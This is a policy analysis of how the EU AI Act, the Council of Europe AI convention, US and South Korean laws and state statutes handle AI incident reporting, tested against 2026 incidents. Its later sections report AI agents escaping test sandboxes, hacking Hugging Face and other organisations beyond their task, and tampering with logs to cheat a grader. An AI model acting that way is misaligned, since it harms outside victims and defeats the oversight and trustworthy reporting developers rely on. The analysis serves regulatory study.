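Developers often use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. A model report is due only at release, so during that time the AI Office may have a notification and a general framework but no detailed safety case for the model.

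Whether the Act applies to such a model at all is an open question, and the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from provisions like these that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

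Other provisions suggest that the Act may cover AI that a company uses only internally. Its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use, so a company that gives its staff an internal coding assistant may have gone beyond testing. The Act can also apply if the staff work in the EU or if people there use the system's output. Article 55 requires providers to address risks from the "development" of a model, as well as from its release and use.

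Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is exempt if a company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty that is not in the law's articles.

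The duty to notify also suggests that the Act applies to some extent before release. If the Act applied only once a model reached customers, it would make little sense to require notification while the company was still training it. This argument is strongest for a model the company plans to sell in Europe. It is much weaker for a model that a Californian company intends to keep for its own researchers, perhaps to build the next model, even though such a model could be among the most dangerous.

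The Code goes further than the Act's clear text. It defines use to include a signatory's own use, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and calls for companies to describe how they have used a model to develop other models. Even so, Delaney and colleagues rightly describe the EU's coverage of internal use as less clear than California's and New York's.

In October 2026, a Commission official offered a compromise, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened in the attack on Hugging Face. This interpretation would cover the incidents that most worry the public, but the Commission would have authority only after a model had left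 the test environment. The official's interpretation also doesn't bind the courts.

### The first months of enforcement

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. The fixed deadlines in Article 73 will therefore have no practical force until those rules apply, so for now the only numerical deadlines for reporting AI incidents under the Act are those in the voluntary Code. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on providers of systemic-risk models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

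The Commission heard about some incidents before its powers began. On 31 July, officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of hacking incidents before these became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials expected further information.

The AI Office first used its new powers to request information from more than 30 providers of general-purpose models, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. The companies answered, and the AI Office began to analyse the replies.

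On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). It also asked about changes to the companies' safety practices and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

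Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have the full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her explanation is consistent with the officials' account from July, because a company can report one incident promptly and miss another. But it means that the duty to report had not given the Commission a complete count, even from two companies that had signed the Code and were cooperating.

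A narrow definition of a reportable incident does less damage in the EU than in California, because the Commission can demand information without waiting for a report. California's office has to wait until a developer decides that an event is reportable. The Commission can ask how often a model has left its test environment, even if no escape counted as a serious incident, and it can fine a company that lies. But officials need some reason to ask the right question, and in this case press reports supplied part of it. A demand for information is also of limited use if the company never recorded what its agents did.

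In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies to its requests. The sources acknowledged that the Act exempts some research, but suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If it does, the companies may challenge that reading, and the courts would then have to settle at least part of the dispute over internal use. Bloomberg also noted that the proceedings could increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

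### Who checks the companies' answers?

In November, The Future Society, two other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers sent European leaders an open letter about enforcement. As Uuk summarises it, they objected that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results, and to be willing to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

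Much else depends on an accurate compute count. If a company counts 9 × 10^24 operations when the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25, it may never notify the Commission, and the AI Office may not know that it has anyone to question. This is unlikely for the best-known companies, because their models are known to be among the most capable, but more plausible for a less familiar developer whose model is close to the threshold.

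The objection is fair for evaluation results, but somewhat too strong. The Code requires samples of the model's outputs and any available reports from outside evaluators, and in many cases it requires developers to use such evaluators. These evaluators must be financially independent of the developer, although the developer normally chooses them. The AI Office can also test a model itself under Article 92, but it may not have enough staff to do so.

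When they finished the safety chapter, the experts who led its drafting issued a statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and for higher pay and faster recruitment to attract technical experts. They had assumed the chapter would apply to only five to 15 providers. But they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. Otherwise, the AI Office could receive hundreds of long model reports, and its staff would have less time to check the few that describe the most dangerous models.

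## What do the Council of Europe convention and other laws do without incident reports from developers?

The Council of Europe's treaty on AI places duties on governments and would not require developers to report anything. A 2022 American law that mentions human extinction also places its duties on government. South Korea's AI law requires companies to submit the results of their risk management, but not a report of each incident. All three show what a law can do about severe AI risks without requiring developers to report incidents promptly to an authority.

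### What the convention asks of states

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A framework convention sets broad principles and leaves each country to decide how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons to prefer this form: detailed duties might be premature, more states would accept a looser treaty, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

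Only states and the EU can join the convention. Under Article 1, they must make sure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to its own public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, such as a developer that runs a model for a tax office. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen.

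The second option is very loose. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in the treaty's explanatory report that a party may not need new legislation and can use administrative or voluntary measures. The report isn't an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government could cite it to argue that safety promises from its AI companies were enough.

The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists declarations from three parties or signatories so far. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies. Ukraine will take other, unspecified measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, which would require developers in Europe to report serious incidents even without the treaty.

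The freedom to choose resulted from a bargain. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews about the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. American officials wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI, partly because Congress had not yet decided how to regulate companies at home. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility on the private sector. The European side accepted a weaker text to attract more countries, knowing that the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. Civil society groups warned that the treaty might become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

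This was a reasonable bargain for the EU, because it gave up nothing at home. But it left the treaty weakest on developers outside the EU, where it might have added the most. If the United States ratified the convention, it could meet its duty regarding OpenAI or Anthropic through voluntary measures.

### Defence, security and research

The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The security exemption depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it, so it could cover a private developer under contract to an intelligence agency. If the developer also sold the same model to hospitals, the convention would still cover that use. It also covers ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake.

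The convention also exempts research and development on systems that have not yet been made available for use, unless testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". A developer that tested a model's hacking skills on a properly isolated network would probably be exempt. If the developer had overlooked a connection to the internet, a party could argue that the test had the potential to interfere with people's privacy from the start, even if the model never used the connection. On this reading, the convention covers some tests earlier than the AI Act, which a Commission official interpreted in October 2026 as requiring the model to have left the test environment.

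The convention doesn't specify whether a developer makes a model "available for use" by giving it to its own staff. The status of models that a company uses only internally is therefore unclear, as it is in the EU.

Hoxtell expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit the treaty's effect. This seems right for catastrophic risk, since much of the danger comes from what private developers do with their newest models, and some of the rest from military use.

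### Catastrophic risk by interpretation

The convention does not mention extinction, mass death or any casualty threshold. In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions. They found no mention in the treaty of loss of control or of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, two dangers specific to very capable models. Eight of the jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the treaty, but Schwab and colleagues concluded that this did not give them any duty directed at such models.

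A lawyer could still argue that the convention covers catastrophic risk, because human rights law protects the right to life and an engineered epidemic would plainly affect that right. Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating AI's risks to human rights, taking account of the severity and probability of potential impacts. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds duration and reversibility. Human extinction would rank above every other harm in severity, duration and irreversibility. But the article doesn't specify how to weigh that against a probability on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so it leaves the same gap as California's phrase "foreseeable and material".

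The drafters mostly had other harms in mind. The explanatory report's examples include the distribution of welfare payments, credit decisions, recruitment, asylum procedures and targeted advertising. Harms in these areas are frequent and affect identifiable people, so authorities can learn about them from complaints. One passage comes closer to addressing loss of control, recommending that, where appropriate, an AI system should have built-in constraints it cannot override and respond to its human operator. But the passage appears in the comments on procedural safeguards and concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether someone receives a benefit.

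Stoyanova argues that abstract wording doesn't necessarily make the obligations weaker, and that the convention's principles can help courts develop human rights law. This is plausible when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, because that person can complain and a court can examine the case. A tail risk has no such victims before a disaster happens. Someone would have to persuade a court that a government had violated their rights by failing to guard against an epidemic that had not occurred, with evidence that only the developer might have.

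Article 16(4) of the convention requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The government itself decides which uses are incompatible, and it can lawfully conclude that it needs no ban. Because the paragraph concerns uses, it does not clearly cover the training of a dangerous model that nobody has used yet. The explanatory report advises governments to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, to check first whether other measures could reduce the risk, and to review any ban so that they can lift it later.

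A government would need information about unreleased models to make this assessment properly. The measures under Article 16 must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use, but the article doesn't require companies to send the documentation to anyone.

### Who reports to whom

Article 24, the only article in the convention with "reporting" in its title, applies to governments. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of the parties' representatives, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. The report does not have to mention any incident, even if one of the party's companies lost control of a model during the period it covers.

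The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention, and it can help settle disputes amicably. It has no power to fine a party, inspect a company or demand a developer's records.

Article 14 comes closest to a duty to inform authorities. Parties must adopt measures to ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and "provided to bodies authorised to access that information". A government could implement this either by requiring developers to file incident reports or by letting a data protection authority request files after a complaint. The article is about remedies for people whose rights have been violated, and it sets no deadline and names no event that would trigger a report.

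Article 26 requires oversight by bodies that act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Parties may give the task to existing bodies, including ones within government. These bodies could receive incident reports, but the convention leaves each party to decide what triggers a report, what it must contain, when it is due and what the penalty is for failing to file it.

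The most useful provision for rare disasters may be Article 25, under which the parties exchange information about AI with significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The exemption for research expressly preserves this duty. If the Commission received a report that a model's weights had been stolen, the EU could use Article 25 to warn Japan or Canada, once they were all parties. However, the duty applies only "as appropriate", and governments can only share what they know, so Article 25 would only pass on reports made under other laws.

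The parties could later add a protocol on incident reporting. This would fit the treaty's design, since the preamble allows for additional instruments on specific issues and the Conference may consider supplements and amendments. Amending the convention itself would be much harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

### One ratification

The convention is not in force. It needs five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories (the EU and 20 states) but only one ratification. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

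The EU's ratification counts toward the five the treaty needs, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not one. Four more ratifications are needed, and the three from member states could come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four member states had ratified it on 20 December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

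Some websites have wrongly reported the treaty's entry into force. An August 2025 update to an article by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, says that enough countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, had ratified the treaty for it to enter into force on 1 November 2025. More than a year later, the Dutch database still showed only signatures for the United Kingdom and Norway, and had no separate entry for France. Anyone who relied on the article would think that these governments already had binding duties under the treaty.

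### An American law on extinction

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition leaves out an unrecoverable collapse. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide.

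The act's duties fall on the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. They must coordinate an assessment of these risks, report to Congress within a year and then every ten years, and expand the government's emergency planning to include protecting civilians in a catastrophe. They must consider threats including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

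The main public result is an assessment that the research institute RAND prepared for the department and published in October 2024, about ten months after the first report to Congress was due. It covers six hazards, including AI. Under the act, the next report is due around the end of 2033.

This approach works much better for asteroids than for AI. Astronomers can find asteroids with telescopes and publish what they see, so the government can assess the hazard without any company's cooperation. Much of the evidence about AI risk is in the test results and internal logs of a few companies, and the act does not require them to hand any of it over. Ten years between assessments is also far too long, because an assessment from 2024 could not have described the models of 2026, let alone those of 2033.

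Unlike the state laws, the act makes some officials responsible for thinking about extinction. It could also support a reporting regime, because the department could use the reports to estimate the risk. By itself, though, the act requires the government to estimate a risk without giving it new ways to observe that risk.

### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also called the Framework Act, took effect in January 2026 and is closer to the laws of California and the EU. According to Schwab and colleagues, South Korea and the EU are the only two of the twenty jurisdictions they compared that impose binding, economy-wide duties on AI providers to assess systemic risk. The same two are also the only ones that use a capability threshold and a power to designate models to decide which models are covered, rather than a written description alone.

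South Korea's safety duties apply to AI systems that are trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Under Article 32, the company must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

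The minister therefore receives information from the developer, which makes this law stronger than the convention or Connecticut's act. But the developer submits an account of how it manages risk, not a report that something has just gone wrong. A company could accurately describe an excellent incident-response procedure to the ministry, then use it to deal with an escaped model without telling the ministry about the escape.

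The coding by Schwab and colleagues supports this reading. They found that South Korea's strongest rules on serious incident reporting apply only within particular sectors. If the Framework Act had imposed such a duty, they would have recorded economy-wide coverage. Nobody on the team was proficient in Korean, so they read the texts with AI translation, but they had translations checked and put their findings for each jurisdiction to outside experts.

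As passed, the act sets a small maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million in California. If a company fails to submit its results, the minister must first investigate and order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. This gives an honest company time to fix a mistake, but it also lets a company stay silent without risk until the ministry notices.

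### Twenty jurisdictions

It is hard to tell from individual laws how unusual a duty to report AI incidents is. The broadest evidence is a draft working paper by Schwab and colleagues. Its sample of jurisdictions without a frontier developer includes the EU, France, Germany, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and serious incident reporting. They relied on the original legal texts, not summaries or news reports. They included guidance, strategies and bills as well as laws in force, and recorded how binding each was.

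If the researchers completed the search for a jurisdiction and found nothing in one of the areas, they recorded a confirmed absence. If the search was incomplete, they recorded the coverage as uncertain. This distinction is an important strength of the method, because an empty cell in an ordinary list of AI laws may only mean that nobody looked. The researchers acknowledge that a confirmed absence means a specified search found nothing, which does not prove that no rule exists.

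Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no provision of their own on serious incident reporting for general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The AI Act applies directly in France and Germany, which narrows the gap there. Some of the other ten have only guidance or drafts. Japan and Kenya, for example, have provisions in all four areas but no binding law in any. Only the EU has binding, economy-wide law in all four.

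Across all four areas, 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Where countries require incident reports, they mostly use channels from older regimes, such as those for supervised firms and online platforms, so the duty to report falls on whoever those regimes already covered. If a model gives dangerously wrong instructions to a bank's payment system, the bank may have to tell its financial regulator, but the developer, which might be the only company able to explain the failure, doesn't have to tell anyone. If the same fault appears in a hospital, a different regulator may receive the report and never connect the two incidents.

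Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to share the result with a named authority, so assessments often stay with whoever made them. Countries' prohibitions restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do. Authorities usually can't enforce a rule against misuse until the misuse happens, whereas a limit on capabilities would require someone to test the model first.

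The study describes only what the rules require, not whether companies obey them or regulators read the reports. Its categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well. It also counts only duties that begin after serious harm, using a threshold from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It would therefore not count a law that required reports only of near misses, even though such a law might be the most useful kind for tail risks.

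A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), does include near misses. It assessed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses. This standard is vaguer than a legal duty with a deadline, and the two surveys cover different samples, so their figures cannot be combined. But both indicate that most governments have not set up a dependable way to learn of AI incidents.

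Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. They are replying to Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without a frontier developer have little power to constrain American developers and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

Leicht's advice would help with only part of the incident-reporting problem. Switzerland could learn about faults in released models by requiring its banks and hospitals to report failures of the models they use. But if an unreleased model escaped its developer's control in California and stopped before doing any harm, no Swiss bank or hospital would see it. The Swiss government would have to hear about the escape from the developer or from another government. The treaty that might one day encourage governments to share such information has only one ratification.

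## Would these laws have told a regulator about the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's reporting regime under SB 53 had been in force for six months. A state official later concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report.

### The attack and its warning signs

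An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents found a way out and went looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement that they had inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers.

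The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they also accessed five customer datasets. About 700 agents took part. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research prototype, and the rest came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

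OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service, and it took the service offline the same day. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later.

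Each of these events was a precursor to the attack in July.

### California's four definitions

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho, who covered the hearing's conclusions for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, does not describe how Snow applied each definition. Only Snow's overall conclusion is official, so the clause-by-clause answers below are interpretations of the statute.

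**Access to model weights.** No account of the attack mentions an injury, so this clause would not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers both kinds of conduct. But the attack was too small to meet the definition, since it killed nobody and the published accounts describe nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

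**Loss of control** is the obvious category for the attack in ordinary language, and it doesn't cover the attack only because nobody was hurt. The clause would probably have covered it before the late amendments noted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Scott Wiener's office had listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" in a California Senate press release as examples of what companies would have to report.

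The definition of deception is the only one that might have applied. Agents tried to trick the program that scored their test, including by trying to tamper with logs, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated the attack. Developers use logs to help monitor their models, so falsifying them could count as a deceptive technique against the developer.

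The deception clause exempts only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to find out whether models could exploit software flaws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of test, but the exception is narrower than that. It also applies only to the deception clause, so if a model escaped during a test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control.

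The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, has the wider exception that KQED attributed to California. The bill cites the attack as an example of the danger but would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

The harder condition to meet in California's deception clause is that the manner of the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI had some grounds to deny that it did. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, the prototype was never meant for release, and OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. But OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California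 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That view is difficult to reconcile with a claim that the agents' conduct demonstrated no material increase in risk.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports. He may have known more from private contacts, but no evidence about the logs was public yet. His conclusion is clearly right about the three definitions that require harm, but more debatable on deception.

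Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### How the facts came out

In November 2025, two months after SB 53 became law, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce it. In this case, the first public information came from the victim.

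Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI received another alert that agents were attacking its internal network. This activity was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating it the next day, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which recognised two that it had already replaced. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its models' role in the intrusion.

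OpenAI therefore made the connection because its agents had also attacked its own systems, and because Hugging Face had investigated well enough to recognise the evidence. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone and broken into a small company with poor security, OpenAI and that company might both have missed the connection.

OpenAI then let in the three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and studied events from 26 June to 13 July. They also state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

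Mission Local reported that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The period they studied also excluded May, when an OpenAI team first noticed agents on the internet. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in those 18 days. A regulator would also want to know what the company knew, when it knew, and why the tests continued, but the researchers had agreed not to examine most of that.

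The state later took up those questions through an investigation, which Attorney General Rob Bonta opened in September. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim.

### The same attack under the other laws

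| Law | Would OpenAI have had to report the attack? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Official: Snow's statement of 10 August 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | Reading of the text, as if the act were in force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably not | Reading of the text, as if the act were in force |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | No | Reading of the text, as if the act were in force; it requires no incident reports to the state |
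| EU AI Act | Possibly | Reading of the text; a Commission official has said that the Act applied, but not that this was a serious incident |

New York and Illinois copied California's four definitions, so the same three do not apply for lack of harm, and only the deception clause could plausibly apply. Snow's view would not bind officials in either state. If an official decided that the clause did apply, the 72-hour reporting period might not have started until OpenAI reviewed the logs, weeks after the attack.

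The answer would have been clearer under the bill that New York's legislature first passed, because its wider definition of a safety incident did not depend on injury. The attack on Hugging Face fits that definition well, and OpenAI's discovery on 5 July may fit it too. Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the attack. He wrote the bill, so he is hardly neutral, but its reporting duty and outside audits make his claim plausible.

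In the EU, OpenAI would have had to report the attack if it led to one of the four results in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The attack caused no known death or injury. It also does not seem to have caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days and, though important to AI developers, is not obviously critical infrastructure. The attack arguably caused serious harm to property, depending on what the stolen code was worth and how much the clean-up cost.

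The most promising ground for requiring a report is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One agent running on GPT-5.6 copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, according to OpenAI's technical report. If those rows contained personal data about people in Europe, publishing them could have broken data protection law.

OpenAI could reply that the Act does not cover a research prototype it never placed on the market. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI described only the other model as "pre-release".

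By signing the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that its model was involved. For this attack, the deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI privately disclosed hacking incidents to the Commission before they became public. If this attack was among them, OpenAI must have reported it on 20 or 21 July, well within the limit. The EU was therefore probably the first regulator to hear about the attack, whether or not OpenAI had a legal duty to report it.

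### Other incidents

The attack was the best documented of several incidents. On 20 July, the day before its announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. Later that month, according to Engadget, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken out of their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. By late August, Meta had also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

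When KQED covered the OpenAI attack in July, it warned that silence from Meta and other developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta's admission a few weeks later confirmed this. The public record of 2026 therefore partly reflects which companies looked for such events and chose to disclose them.

On 4 September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not previously disclosed it. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover this incident or those at Anthropic and Meta either, although no official appears to have ruled on them publicly.

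An earlier case from Anthropic shows how hard it can be to classify an escape. In April, a researcher asked an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then worked out a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. A rule that exempted anything a tester had requested would therefore exempt the escape but not the internet access.

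The table sets out the dates for the main cases, with delays counted in calendar days.

| Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to a victim, supplier or government | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission, by 26 May | Around 26 May | No known notice at the time | 26 August, in OpenAI's technical report | About 92 days from discovery to the full account |
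| OpenAI agents take over an internal software service, from 26 June | Alert on 27 June; takeover found on 5 July | Software supplier told of the flaw on 6 July | 26 August, in OpenAI's technical report | 1 day from finding the takeover to telling the supplier; 52 days to the full account |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July; authorities also told, date unclear | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July | 9 days from the start of the attack to discovery and notice; 10 days to OpenAI's announcement |
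| OpenAI agents hijack a German website, May | Date unclear | Date unclear | 4 September, by Reuters | 96 to 126 days from the event to publication |
| Anthropic models infiltrate three organisations | Date unclear | European Commission told before publication | July | Unclear |

Once OpenAI realised what its agents had done to Hugging Face, it told the victim the same day and the public the next. None of the laws would have made it act faster. The long delays involved earlier events that caused no obvious harm to outsiders.

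A reporting duty might have made the most difference on 5 July. If the takeover of the internal service had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even a report on 8 July might not have prevented anything, because neither New York nor Illinois authorises its reporting office to halt a test. But it would have let someone outside the company ask why the evaluations had resumed.

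### Was the narrow trigger a mistake?

California has a reasonable defence, because the attack injured no one, the victim contained it, and OpenAI later published far more than the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 would have required. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and complained that Bonta's lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major developer has found. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

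A spokesperson for the OES said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If developers reported every odd event in every test, a small office could easily miss the important ones. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control in a year, a number based on Bonta's complaint, the office would receive 400 reports. The US nuclear regulator's precursor programme used to screen about that many each year. California has no comparable programme yet, but the volume itself would be manageable.

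This defence is a much better reason for not telling the state about a minor escape than for not telling it about an attack by 700 agents on another company. A requirement to report unauthorised access to a third party's systems would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the German website and Anthropic's three organisations, without requiring a report on every failed test.

Voluntary disclosure is also less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had published, when concealment would have been risky. In the German case, no such publication is known to have prompted disclosure, and the public learned of the incident from a news agency after more than three months.

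The three legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws responded by asking for more voluntary action. On 4 September, they called on the leading companies to agree on a framework for pacing development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not offer the framework as a replacement for legislation.

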